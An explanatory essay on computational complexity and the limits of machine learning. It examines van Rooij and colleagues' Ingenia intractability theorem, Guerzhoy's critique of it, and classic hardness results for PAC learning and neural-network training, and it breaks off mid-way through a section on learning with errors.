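# Could breakthroughs in algorithms or hardware overturn the computational limits on machine learning?

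## What is a computational limit on learning, and in what ways can one fall?

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. A spam filter, for instance, is learned from many messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam. Learning uses examples, computing steps, memory, electricity and money. A computational limit on learning is a claim that some learning task needs at least a certain amount of one of these resources. The limits that people argue about are those where the amount is more than anyone could supply. Most such claims come from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size.

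Some researchers draw strong conclusions from the theory. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij and colleagues present a proof that creating a system with human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast for any computer to keep up. A common reply is the breakthrough objection. Many computing problems looked hopeless until somebody found a clever method or built a different sort of machine, and nobody can predict everything that people or AI systems will invent. On this view, a proof that learning is out of reach may reflect only what we know today, and one unforeseen algorithm or device could remove the limit.

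The objection has a historical precedent. In a comment on *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorists Fortnow and Gasarch, a reader named Patrick cited the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Mathematicians eventually proved it using techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed the problem. A few centuries ago, people could easily have said that nobody would ever prove it, because a proof has to account for every possible arrangement. Whether new techniques could also overturn a given limit on learning depends on the basis for that limit, which takes a few terms to explain.

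### Running time and growth

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that solves every instance of a problem. Its running time is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of size n, written as a function of n. Theorists care mostly about how fast this function grows. If it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. If it grows like 2ⁿ, so that each extra unit of input doubles the work, the algorithm runs in exponential time.

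As the input size n grows, exponential running times quickly become much longer than polynomial ones. *Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979), the standard textbook on the subject, tabulates running times for a machine that takes one step per microsecond. At n = 60, an n² algorithm takes 0.0036 seconds, an n⁵ algorithm takes 13 minutes, and a 2ⁿ algorithm takes 366 centuries.

### 3-SAT, P and NP

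The problem 3-SAT will serve as the running example. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". All the clauses have to hold at once. An example with three variables and three clauses is

(p₁ or p₂ or p₃) and (not-p₁ or p₂ or not-p₃) and (p₁ or not-p₂ or not-p₃).

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Here, five of the eight possible choices do, including setting every variable to true. The obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ choices for n variables, but checking any one choice takes only a quick pass through the clauses.

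P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. 3-SAT is in NP because a satisfying choice is such evidence. Everything in P is also in NP. Most theorists believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved it.

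A reduction is a fast translation from one problem into another that preserves the yes-or-no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a reduction from 3-SAT to the independent set problem, which asks whether a network contains k points with no link between any two of them. Each clause becomes a triangle whose corners are labeled with the clause's three entries. Corners with contradictory labels, such as p₁ and not-p₁, are also linked, and k is the number of clauses. An independent set of k points must contain exactly one corner from each triangle and no two with contradictory labels, so making all the chosen entries true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any assignment of truth values that satisfies the formula yields such a set. A fast algorithm for independent set would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

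A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that 3-SAT is NP-hard, and researchers have since used chains of reductions like the one above to prove that many other problems are NP-hard too. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

Learning algorithms usually rely on chance, for example when they shuffle the data or start from random settings, so the class BPP also matters. It contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm with access to random bits can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Running the algorithm many times and taking the majority answer can make that chance very small. *Complexity and Lean* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) uses an error of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Showing that no randomized learner can do a task therefore usually requires assuming that some problem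 in NP lies outside BPP, which is a slightly stronger assumption than that P and NP differ.

All of these are worst-case notions. 3-SAT is hard in the worst case if every algorithm is slow on at least some formulas, but the formulas people care about may not be among them. In *AI and Intro Theory*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2025) observe that today's tools solve many practical instances of NP-hard problems well. They treat a hardness proof as a reason to try other approaches, where an earlier generation might have given up. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, which means that typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution are hard. Cryptography needs it because a code that is secure for only a few keys is worthless. It is often the more relevant notion for learning too, since training data come from some distribution and not from an adversary.

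### Four kinds of limit

People use the word "limit" for claims with very different support.

The firmest limits are unconditional lower bounds, which are proofs, resting on no unproved assumption, that every method of a stated kind needs at least a given amount of some resource. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm. In learning, the clearest unconditional bounds concern the number of examples. Suppose each input consists of 30 yes-or-no features, which makes about 1.07 billion possible inputs, and a separate coin toss determines the correct label of each. A learner that has seen the labels of some inputs can only guess the rest, and on average it will guess half of them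 correctly. To be right on 90% of all inputs on average, it must have seen 80% of them, or about 859 million. A faster computer would not help, because the learner has no information about the labels it hasn't seen.

Nothing removes a bound like that, but people can often change the task. If the label is known to depend on only one of the 30 features, only 60 rules are possible, and a dozen random examples will nearly always be enough to identify the right one. The exact task a theorem covers therefore matters a great deal.

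A conditional lower bound is a proof that a problem is hard if some hardness assumption is true. A hardness assumption is an unproved statement that no sufficiently fast algorithm exists for some other problem. The proof is normally a reduction, which shows that a fast algorithm for the first problem would refute the assumption. NP-hardness results work this way, with "P is not NP" as the assumption. Garey and Johnson say only that a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would take "a major breakthrough". The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is also conditional.

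A limit of this kind falls when the assumption behind it is refuted. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time and which supported many other hardness results. Whether the problems in those results are hard is now an open question. As Fortnow and Gasarch note in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false, so a problem that theorists had called hard because of ETH may still be hard, though that proof no longer holds.

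Many other supposed limits are just the amount of computation the best known method needs. Nobody has shown that a faster method is impossible, or even that one would have surprising consequences. Finding one would remove the limit, and the gain can be enormous. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through n cities, and trying every route means checking up to n! of them. In 1962 Richard Bellman found a method that takes about 2ⁿn² steps. For 20 cities that is roughly 420 million steps against 2.4 billion billion routes, nearly six billion times fewer, although the number of steps still grows exponentially. A more recent example is matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the work in training a neural network. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes an algorithm, found by AI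 in October 2026, that reduces the growth to roughly n^2.25.

Counting on this for any particular problem would be a mistake. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), a survey of progress across families of algorithms, found that around half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to change how and where people could use them. For moderate-sized problems, 30% to 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

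Lastly, there are physical and economic limits on how fast a chip can switch, how much power a site can draw, and how much a company can spend. Better engineering and more money raise these limits, up to whatever physics allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* puts the minimum time for a single computing step at the shortest interval that physicists think anyone could measure, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. An ordinary processor's clock cycle is more than 10³³ times longer. Hardware could therefore become far faster in principle, but how much that would help depends on the algorithm.

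### What a faster machine buys

Suppose a computer can carry out T steps in the time available. A polynomial-time algorithm that needs n² steps can handle inputs up to size √T, and a machine k times faster multiplies that limit by √k. An exponential-time algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps can handle inputs up to size log₂T, and the faster machine only adds log₂k to that limit. A machine a million times faster therefore multiplies the largest input size by 1,000 for the n² algorithm but adds only about 20 to it for the 2ⁿ algorithm.

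The same calculation for one hour of computing, starting from a machine that takes a million steps per second, gives these largest values of n:

| Steps needed | Original machine | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 60,000 | 1.9 million | 60 million |
| n³ | 1,500 | 15,000 | 153,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 31 | 41 | 51 |

Even absurdly fast hardware would change little in the bottom row. The 10³³-fold speedup that physics might allow would add about 110 to n. Princeton's *Intractability*, a page of teaching notes on algorithms, describes a more extreme case in which every electron in the universe is a supercomputer that runs for the universe's whole lifetime. Together they could take about 10¹⁰⁸ steps, enough for a 2ⁿ method to reach n = 358. If a learning task really needs 2ⁿ steps and n runs to the thousands, faster machines of the ordinary kind won't overcome the limit,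 and only a better algorithm or a machine that works on different principles could help.

Growth rates describe what happens as n goes to infinity, but real tasks have finite sizes. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern objects that arguments that computational complexity will keep AI weak ignore constant factors and additional resources, among other things. This is a fair objection to some of them. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps is exponential, but at n = 1,000,000 the formula equals only 2.

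### Algorithms that are faster only on paper

Large constant factors and exponents can also make a breakthrough useless in practice. A galactic algorithm is faster in theory, but only on inputs too large ever to occur. Richard Lipton introduced the term in *Galactic Algorithms* (2010) and credited the name to Ken Regan. One of his examples is the theory of graph minors, which guarantees polynomial-time algorithms for a wide range of network problems. Their constants are so large that David Johnson joked that anyone would prefer a running time of n⁷⁰ on any network that fits in the known universe. Lipton also imagined an algorithm for satisfiability that runs in n^(2^100) steps, which would prove that P equals NP but be far too slow to use.

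The algorithm that refuted ETH seems to be a current example of a limit falling mathematically without the problem becoming faster to solve in practice. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) predict in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind practical 3-SAT solvers.

Whether an algorithm counts as galactic depends partly on hardware and the programmer's skill. Lipton counted early fast methods for matrix multiplication as galactic, including Volker Strassen's, which takes about n^2.81 steps. The computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher objected in the comments that students' versions of Strassen's method beat the schoolbook method on matrices only a few dozen wide. Another commenter replied that the schoolbook method suits modern chips far better, and that if this makes it ten times faster, Strassen's method catches up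 only at a width of about 155,000. Lipton thought galactic algorithms were valuable anyway, because they can contain ideas that later lead to usable methods and because they show which beliefs about hardness were wrong.

### Theorems hold for a model

Every lower bound applies to some model of computation, a precise description of what a machine may do in one step. For ordinary computers, the choice of model hardly affects which problems fall into broad classes such as P. A Turing machine, the simple tape-based device that theorists use as a standard, can imitate a modern computer's memory addressing with at most a cubic increase in time, so a problem in P for one is in P for the other. Quantum computers may be different, because Peter Shor's algorithm factors whole numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for an ordinary one.

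Other models restrict the method rather than the machine, so a correct theorem can be easy to avoid by using a different method. Any algorithm that sorts n items only by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons. But a teacher with a million exam scripts marked from 0 to 100 can sort them into 101 piles, one for each mark, without comparing any two scripts. The lower bound that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on November 23, 2026, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is limited in a similar way. It shows that the permanent, a function of an n-by-n table of numbers, has no polynomial-size circuit made only of additions, multiplications and constants. That settled a question open since the late 1970s, and no future invention will overturn it for such circuits. However, the theorem does not cover ordinary programs that also inspect the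 individual digits of a number and branch on what they find. Several of the best-known hardness theorems about learning similarly apply only to learners that receive averages over the data and never a single example.

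## What is the argument that human-level AI cannot be reached by learning?

The Ingenia theorem has the boldest conclusion about AI of any hardness theorem. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues proved it in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, in response to the claim that machine learning will inevitably produce human-level AI, and soon. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human-level cognition could exist in principle. But they deny that anyone could find such a program by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

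### The AI-by-Learning problem

The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a human. Dr. Ingenia can keep drawing examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. The data contain no errors or bias, and the engineer may use any training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The conditions are deliberately easy because a task that is hard under ideal conditions is at least as hard under real ones.

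The formal version uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | A situation, written as a string of n bits |
| b | A behaviour, written as a string of m bits |
| B | The set of all possible behaviours |
| B_s | The behaviours that a human might show in situation s |
| D | The distribution that supplies the pairs (s, b); D_n is its version for situations of n bits |
| A | The algorithm that training produces; L_A is its written description |
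| K | The greatest length that L_A may have |
| ε(n) | The margin by which A must beat guessing |
| δ(n) | The probability with which training must produce such an A |

The engineer receives K and a way of sampling from D. The task is to find a description L_A, no longer than K, of an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for a random situation s from D_n. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score that pure guessing would get. If there are eight possible behaviours and two of them are human-like in each situation, guessing scores 25%.

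The margin ε and the confidence δ only have to be non-negligible, which means that for some fixed power d, they are at least 1/n^d once n is large enough. This is a very weak requirement. With d = 2 and n = 1,000, both can be one in a million. Training may then fail 999,999 times in a million, and when it succeeds, the program in the example above needs to behave like a human only 25.0001% of the time.

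Dr. Ingenia also chooses a family of algorithms to search, such as neural networks. The family must be able to express at least simple networks, logical circuits or something equivalent. Every algorithm in the family may run quickly, so any difficulty lies in finding A rather than running it.

The Ingenia theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable: no method solves it in polynomial time.

### How the proof works

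The proof is a reduction from a more artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a number k and a source of examples (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. The problem is to decide which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. In the perfect case, some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x. In the chance case, no program of size at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 1,000 and c = 1/2, that limit is better than a coin toss by about three parts in ten billion.

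Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. The following procedure then solves Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M on samples from the source to get a program A.
3. Measure A's accuracy on fresh samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the most accurate program.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it does not.

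In the perfect case, a suitable program exists, so each run of M finds one with probability at least δ. In the chance case, no program of the permitted length clearly beats a coin toss, so M cannot return one that does. Suppose δ and ε are both 0.01. In the perfect case, 500 runs of M would all fail with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the procedure tests each program on 250,000 fresh samples and sets the cut-off at 50.5%, it gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. For smaller values of δ and ε, the numbers of runs and samples grow only polynomially.

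M would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara (2022) proved to be NP-hard in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. The Ingenia theorem relies on that result. Hirahara's reduction uses random bits, so a fast randomized algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance would put every problem in NP into BPP. The theorem is therefore a lower bound conditional on NP not being contained in BPP, though its authors call the task "intrinsically computationally intractable".

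Most theorists believe the assumption, and it survived the refutation of ETH. However, it implies only that the time needed grows faster than every polynomial. NP-hardness alone therefore doesn't support van Rooij and colleagues' claim that situations of real-world complexity will necessarily take an astronomical amount of resources.

### Where the hardness comes from

Hirahara's construction shows what sort of data the theorem is about. It starts from a formula made only of "and" and "or". The problem is to find the smallest number of variables that must be true to make the formula true. Even approximating this number is NP-hard.

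To turn the question into a learning problem, Hirahara gives every variable a long random key. Each example starts with a random bit y, which Hirahara splits into shares, one for each variable. The shares of a group of variables reveal y only if making those variables true would satisfy the formula. Hirahara then encrypts each share with its variable's key. The encrypted shares together form x, and y is the label.

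For the formula "(p and q) or r", the share for r can be y itself. The share for p can be a random bit u, and the share for q can be u if y is 0 and the opposite of u if y is 1. A program that has stored the key for r, or the keys for both p and q, can always work out y. A program that has only the key for p gets no information about y.

If a small group of variables satisfies the formula, a short program can store their keys and predict y perfectly. If every satisfying group is large, a short program cannot store enough keys, and Hirahara proves that it predicts y almost no better than a coin toss. Anyone who could use the examples to tell which case holds would have solved the original NP-hard problem.

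Without the length limit K, the problem would be easy. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, can find a program that fits the examples. This works because y always depends on whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions of x is odd or even. A program can record which positions matter with n bits, one for each position. It is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would also fit the examples.

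These examples are therefore hard for Dr. Ingenia only if K is smaller than about n, which means that the entire trained program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. Real AI systems don't fit this condition; an image-recognition network with tens of millions of parameters, for example, is far larger than any image it classifies. Van Rooij and colleagues consider an engineer who buys more memory, which raises the limit to K′. A modest purchase would make the problem easy on Hirahara's examples.

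A different proof might avoid this weakness. As Hirahara notes, researchers can show that learning is hard even when the program's length is unlimited, but only under cryptographic assumptions. These are stronger than the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP.

### Future methods and existing systems

The proof relies only on what M outputs, so it covers today's neural networks and every future learning algorithm that an ordinary computer can run. By the theorem, a learning algorithm that overcame the limit would yield a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP. Faster conventional chips wouldn't remove the limit, since they don't change how the number of steps grows. A quantum learner would yield only a quantum algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance, so ruling it out requires the further assumption that quantum computers cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly.

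Van Rooij and colleagues also reject the idea of building human-level AI piece by piece, with separate models for abilities such as language, vision and reasoning. If engineers could both learn all the pieces and combine them in polynomial time, they would have a polynomial-time method for the whole, which the theorem rules out. So even if the pieces were learnable in polynomial time, combining them would be intractable.

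"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes from this that no existing AI system can be a solution to AI-by-Learning, because engineers built all of them in a limited time. It calls these systems "decoys" that must differ greatly from humans, however impressive they look. As evidence, it cites studies in which apparent human-likeness disappeared under more careful testing, including work on speech recognition and on rarer features of language. According to the paper, anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is not testing it critically enough.

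In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two of the authors, van Rooij and Guest, repeat the argument for psychologists. They warn researchers against using AI systems in place of human participants, partly because they consider such systems only decoys. In a Radboud University news item about the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, even with astronomical resources.

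The decoy claim is less well supported than the theorem, partly because the theorem describes what happens as n grows and doesn't give a value of n at which learning becomes infeasible. According to the paper, small cases may be solvable in practice. The theorem therefore cannot show that any particular system, trained on a particular amount of data, has failed.

The other reason is that failing the theorem's test means doing barely better than guessing. Suppose the situation is a piece of text, the behaviour is the next word, and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. Even if 100 of those words would be natural continuations, a random guess would be one of them only once in 500 tries. Language models pick a natural word nearly every time. Careful tests may well show that such a model differs from people in important ways, but they would be applying a much stricter standard of human-likeness than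 the formal definition, and the theorem doesn't cover that standard.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The main published criticism is *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), by Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Guerzhoy argues that the symbol D changes meaning partway through the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, however, D is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, such as Hirahara's encrypted shares, and M has to learn from that. A method that learns human behaviour well may be useless on encrypted shares. In that case the procedure in the proof would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

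Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix requires M to work "regardless of the distribution". On that reading the proof works, but the problem becomes learning any function at all from examples, which has no special connection to human cognition. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are not learnable. According to Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the proof does establish that, under standard assumptions, systems like language models cannot learn some functions that a computer can sample from in polynomial time.

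Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules, and the images they see have edges, textures and objects arranged in regular ways. An engineer can therefore rule out most distributions before seeing any data.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out learning that already works. The proof doesn't depend on the behaviour being human, so one could replace "human-level AI" throughout with "recognizing the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. It would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have been doing it successfully since 2012.

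A defender could answer that ImageNet is a narrow task of fixed size, whereas human cognition deals with an unlimited range of situations. Van Rooij and colleagues stress this difference, but the proof does not use it. To use it, they would have to show that the wide range of human behaviour makes it resemble the hard distributions, and breadth alone does not make a distribution hard.

*How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (van Rooij, 2015) considers what to conclude when a theory of some mental capacity turns out to be NP-hard. The theory may be an overgeneralization, meaning that it gives the right answers for every input people actually handle but also covers inputs they never handle. A version restricted to the realistic inputs may be tractable. AI-by-Learning with an arbitrary D is likewise an overgeneralization of the task of learning from human data,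 so its hardness doesn't carry over to the restricted task.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the Ingenia theorem, published Guerzhoy's critique in 2026. The article by van Rooij and Guest from the same year treats the theorem as established and does not discuss the objection in its main text.

### Could the proof be repaired?

Repairing the argument would require connecting the hard distributions to human behaviour, and Guerzhoy describes several barriers to this. The most basic is that a proof about the distribution of human-like behaviour needs a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

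One way around this is to look for a part of human behaviour that is demonstrably hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, for instance, so the data might include the results of people's arbitrary computations. Guerzhoy doubts that this works. Human working memory is small, so people do long computations on paper. If the training data include the written steps, learning becomes easier. If the data leave the steps out, the task may become impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, neither a learner nor a human observer could predict the messages that a person produces with a secret random key. Most of the algorithms that people carry out may also be well known, and the training data could contain code for them.

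Another barrier to proving that human behaviour is unlearnable is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. No method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but one with the right bias can be far better on a particular kind of data. Researchers believe this is why convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, learn well from photographs. A proof would have to rule out every bias that might suit human behaviour.

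No proof can show that learning a single distribution is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. A "learner" that ignores its data and prints that program would be extremely fast, and would succeed whenever K is large enough to hold the program. This does not help engineers, because nobody knows the program, but it means that learning can only be intractable for a family of distributions, where one learner has to cope with all of them. A repaired theorem would have to specify such a family, perhaps the behaviour of all possible people or societies, and prove that it contains hard cases.

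Guerzhoy also argues from evolution, a physical process that has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, so arguments against language models may beg the question by assuming it.

The argument makes it more plausible that some physical process can produce human-level cognition, but we can infer little from it about whether P = NP. Evolution produced particular brains under particular conditions, over billions of years and without learning from samples of human behaviour. It did not have to solve every instance of an NP-hard problem. The simpler explanation is that making a human-level mind was never a worst-case problem, which is compatible with P ≠ NP.

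### Defeating the premise or the application

To disprove the theorem's premise, someone would have to show that NP is contained in BPP, for example by finding a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. This would be one of the greatest breakthroughs in computer science. Finding a short, fast program that agrees with a given set of examples is itself a search problem in NP, so with a practical algorithm for such problems, an engineer could search directly for the shortest fast program that matches a record of human behaviour. A galactic algorithm, which runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use in practice, would also invalidate the proof, but it would not help anyone train a model.

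The theorem's application to AI is much easier to overturn. It fails if human behaviour has enough structure for a feasible learner to exploit, or if the trained program is allowed to be longer than the description of one situation. The theorem does not cover either case, so neither requires an NP-hard problem to become easy. The 30-feature example in the previous section works the same way.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar point about complexity arguments in general. Even if a general problem is hard, people may solve a particular instance through a regularity in it, a heuristic, an approximation or a probabilistic method, or avoid having to solve it. Of these, regularity is the one that matters against the Ingenia theorem. Approximation and randomness don't help, because the theorem already allows random methods and requires only a tiny improvement on guessing.

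People who hope a breakthrough will overturn the theorem therefore concede too much, because they accept that it rules out reaching human-level AI by learning. Finding a learner with the right bias for human data may still take new ideas, and Guerzhoy does not claim that anyone will find one. But such a learner would not need to solve 3-SAT, or any other NP-hard problem, in polynomial time.

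## Which learning problems are hard, and what does each result assume?

The hard examples behind the Ingenia theorem become easy if the trained program is allowed to be long. Other hardness theorems about learning, dating back to the 1980s, don't limit the program's length. Each covers a precisely defined family of rules. Almost all depend on an unproven assumption, which determines what a breakthrough would have to achieve.

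### PAC learning

Leslie Valiant gave the standard definition of learning in 1984. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The definition starts with a class C of rules, each of which gives a yes-or-no label to every string of n bits. Someone picks a target rule c from C and a distribution D over the inputs, and the learner knows neither choice. The learner receives random examples (x, c(x)), with x drawn from D, and must output a rule h. With probability at least 1 − δ, this rule has to satisfy

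Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ ε

for a fresh x from D. The class is efficiently PAC learnable if one algorithm achieves this for every target and every distribution, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the target's description.

A shortage of data is rarely the obstacle. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. So with probability at least 1 − δ, any rule in C that fits (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) random examples is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time. If C contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules and both ε and δ are 0.01, about 70,000 examples suffice. The difficulty is finding a rule that fits, because trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is infeasible. The theorems below are about whether a faster method exists.

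A proper learner has to output a rule from C itself. An improper learner may output any fast program that predicts well. The difference can decide whether a problem is hard, as in the case of rules that join three "and" terms with "or":

(x₁ and x₂) or (not-x₃ and x₄) or x₅.

Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that learning such rules properly is NP-hard. But multiplying out the rule gives an equivalent one made of three-entry clauses like those in 3-SAT, with one entry from each term:

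(x₁ or not-x₃ or x₅) and (x₁ or x₄ or x₅) and (x₂ or not-x₃ or x₅) and (x₂ or x₄ or x₅).

An improper learner can start with every possible clause, of which there are at most 8n³, and delete each one that is false on some positive example. The remaining clauses predict well, though the learner never finds the three original terms. With 100 features, a computer can check the at most eight million clauses in seconds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, draws the same contrast between the two kinds of hardness. Someone who only wants good predictions does not need a proper learner, so improper hardness is the more serious obstacle.

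### Fitting a small network

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of just three units is NP-hard. Each unit computes a halfspace, meaning it multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. Two hidden units read the n input features, and an output unit combines their answers. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network label every training example correctly.

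In the simplest version, the output is yes only when both hidden units say yes. The proof is a reduction from set splitting, an NP-hard problem. Given the membership lists of a school's clubs, can one divide the students into two groups so that no club lies entirely within one group? Each student becomes one input feature, and the training data consist of three kinds of example:

- With all features off, the label is yes.
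- With only one student's feature on, the label is no.
- With the features of exactly one club's members on, the label is yes.

Suppose some weights fit these examples. At least one hidden unit must reject each single-student example. Put the students whom the first unit rejects in group one and the others in group two. Now suppose group one contains a whole club. The first unit accepts the all-off example, whose sum is zero, so its threshold is below zero. It rejects each club member individually, so each member's weight is at or below that negative threshold. The sum for the club's example is the total of these weights, so it is also at or below the threshold, and the unit rejects the club. But the club's label is yes, so group one cannot contain a whole club. The same argument applies to group two.

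Conversely, any valid split gives weights that work. The first unit uses a weight of −1 for students in group one, a weight of n for everyone else, and a threshold of −1/2. The second unit does the same for group two. A fast training algorithm would therefore solve set splitting quickly.

The theorem applies only to a learner that must use this particular network. Blum and Rivest gave an example in which a richer network removes the difficulty. If the output depends on whether the two hidden units agree, training is still NP-hard. But the units agree exactly when the product of their two sums (each measured from its threshold) is positive, and that product is a weighted sum of the features and of products of pairs of features. A single unit that receives those products as extra inputs can therefore represent the rule, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

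Modern networks use a different unit, the ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel and colleagues, 2020) proved that finding the best fit is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. With two or more, it is NP-hard even if some network of the required form fits the data perfectly. These results again concern proper learning and assume only that P and NP differ.

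The same paper also gives sharper bounds on how long training must take. For example, finding the best-fitting ReLU to within ε should take time exponential in 1/ε². For these bounds, Goel and colleagues used two stronger assumptions, each for different results. The first, Gap-ETH, is that it takes exponential time even to tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every choice of values violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses. Any algorithm that solves 3-SAT can also tell these apart, so the subexponential algorithm that disproved ETH in October 2026 also disproved Gap-ETH. The second is that it takes exponential time to approximate the densest subgraph problem, which asks for the k points of a network with the most links among them. For networks with few links per point, this problem translates into a 3-SAT formula of length proportional to the network's size, so the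 new algorithm solves those cases in subexponential time too.

Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier had also used ETH to argue that brute-force methods for training two-layer ReLU networks were essentially optimal as the number of input features grows. That argument is no longer supported either, but the NP-hardness results are unaffected.

### A good predictor would break a cipher

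Proving that improper learning is hard requires ruling out every fast program as a predictor. For now, any such proof must assume at least that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, a learner could quickly find a short, fast program that fits the data. That assumption alone seems not to be enough. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that the usual kinds of reduction cannot derive improper hardness from it unless another widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

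Michael Kearns and Valiant found a way around this in 1989 by using cryptography. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Suppose a learning algorithm works for a class of rules that includes the cipher's decryption rules. An attacker can then proceed as follows:

1. Choose many random bits and encrypt each with the public key.
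2. Give the learner the ciphertexts as inputs and the original bits as labels. The rule that connects them is decryption with the secret key.
3. Take the program h that the learner returns.
4. Run h on a ciphertext that somebody else has sent.

If h predicts the hidden bit even slightly better than a coin toss, the cipher is insecure. The attacker doesn't need to recover the secret key. The argument also covers improper learners, because h can have any form.

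This applies to simple rules only if decryption itself is simple. One of Kearns and Valiant's ciphers was RSA, which decrypts a number by raising it to a secret power. Computing a large power takes many steps in sequence, so they attached to each ciphertext its square, the square of that, and so on. Anyone can compute these extra numbers, so they don't help an attacker, but decryption now only has to multiply some of them together, which small Boolean formulas can do. Kearns and Valiant concluded that such formulas, along with finite automata and networks with a few layers of threshold units, are hard to learn if RSA is secure or if factoring is hard.

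Later results mostly rest on lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a grid point that is close to the origin, though not the origin itself. The link to learning is learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. LWE hides a secret list s of n whole numbers, taken modulo q. Each sample consists of a random list a and the number

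b = a·s + e (mod q),

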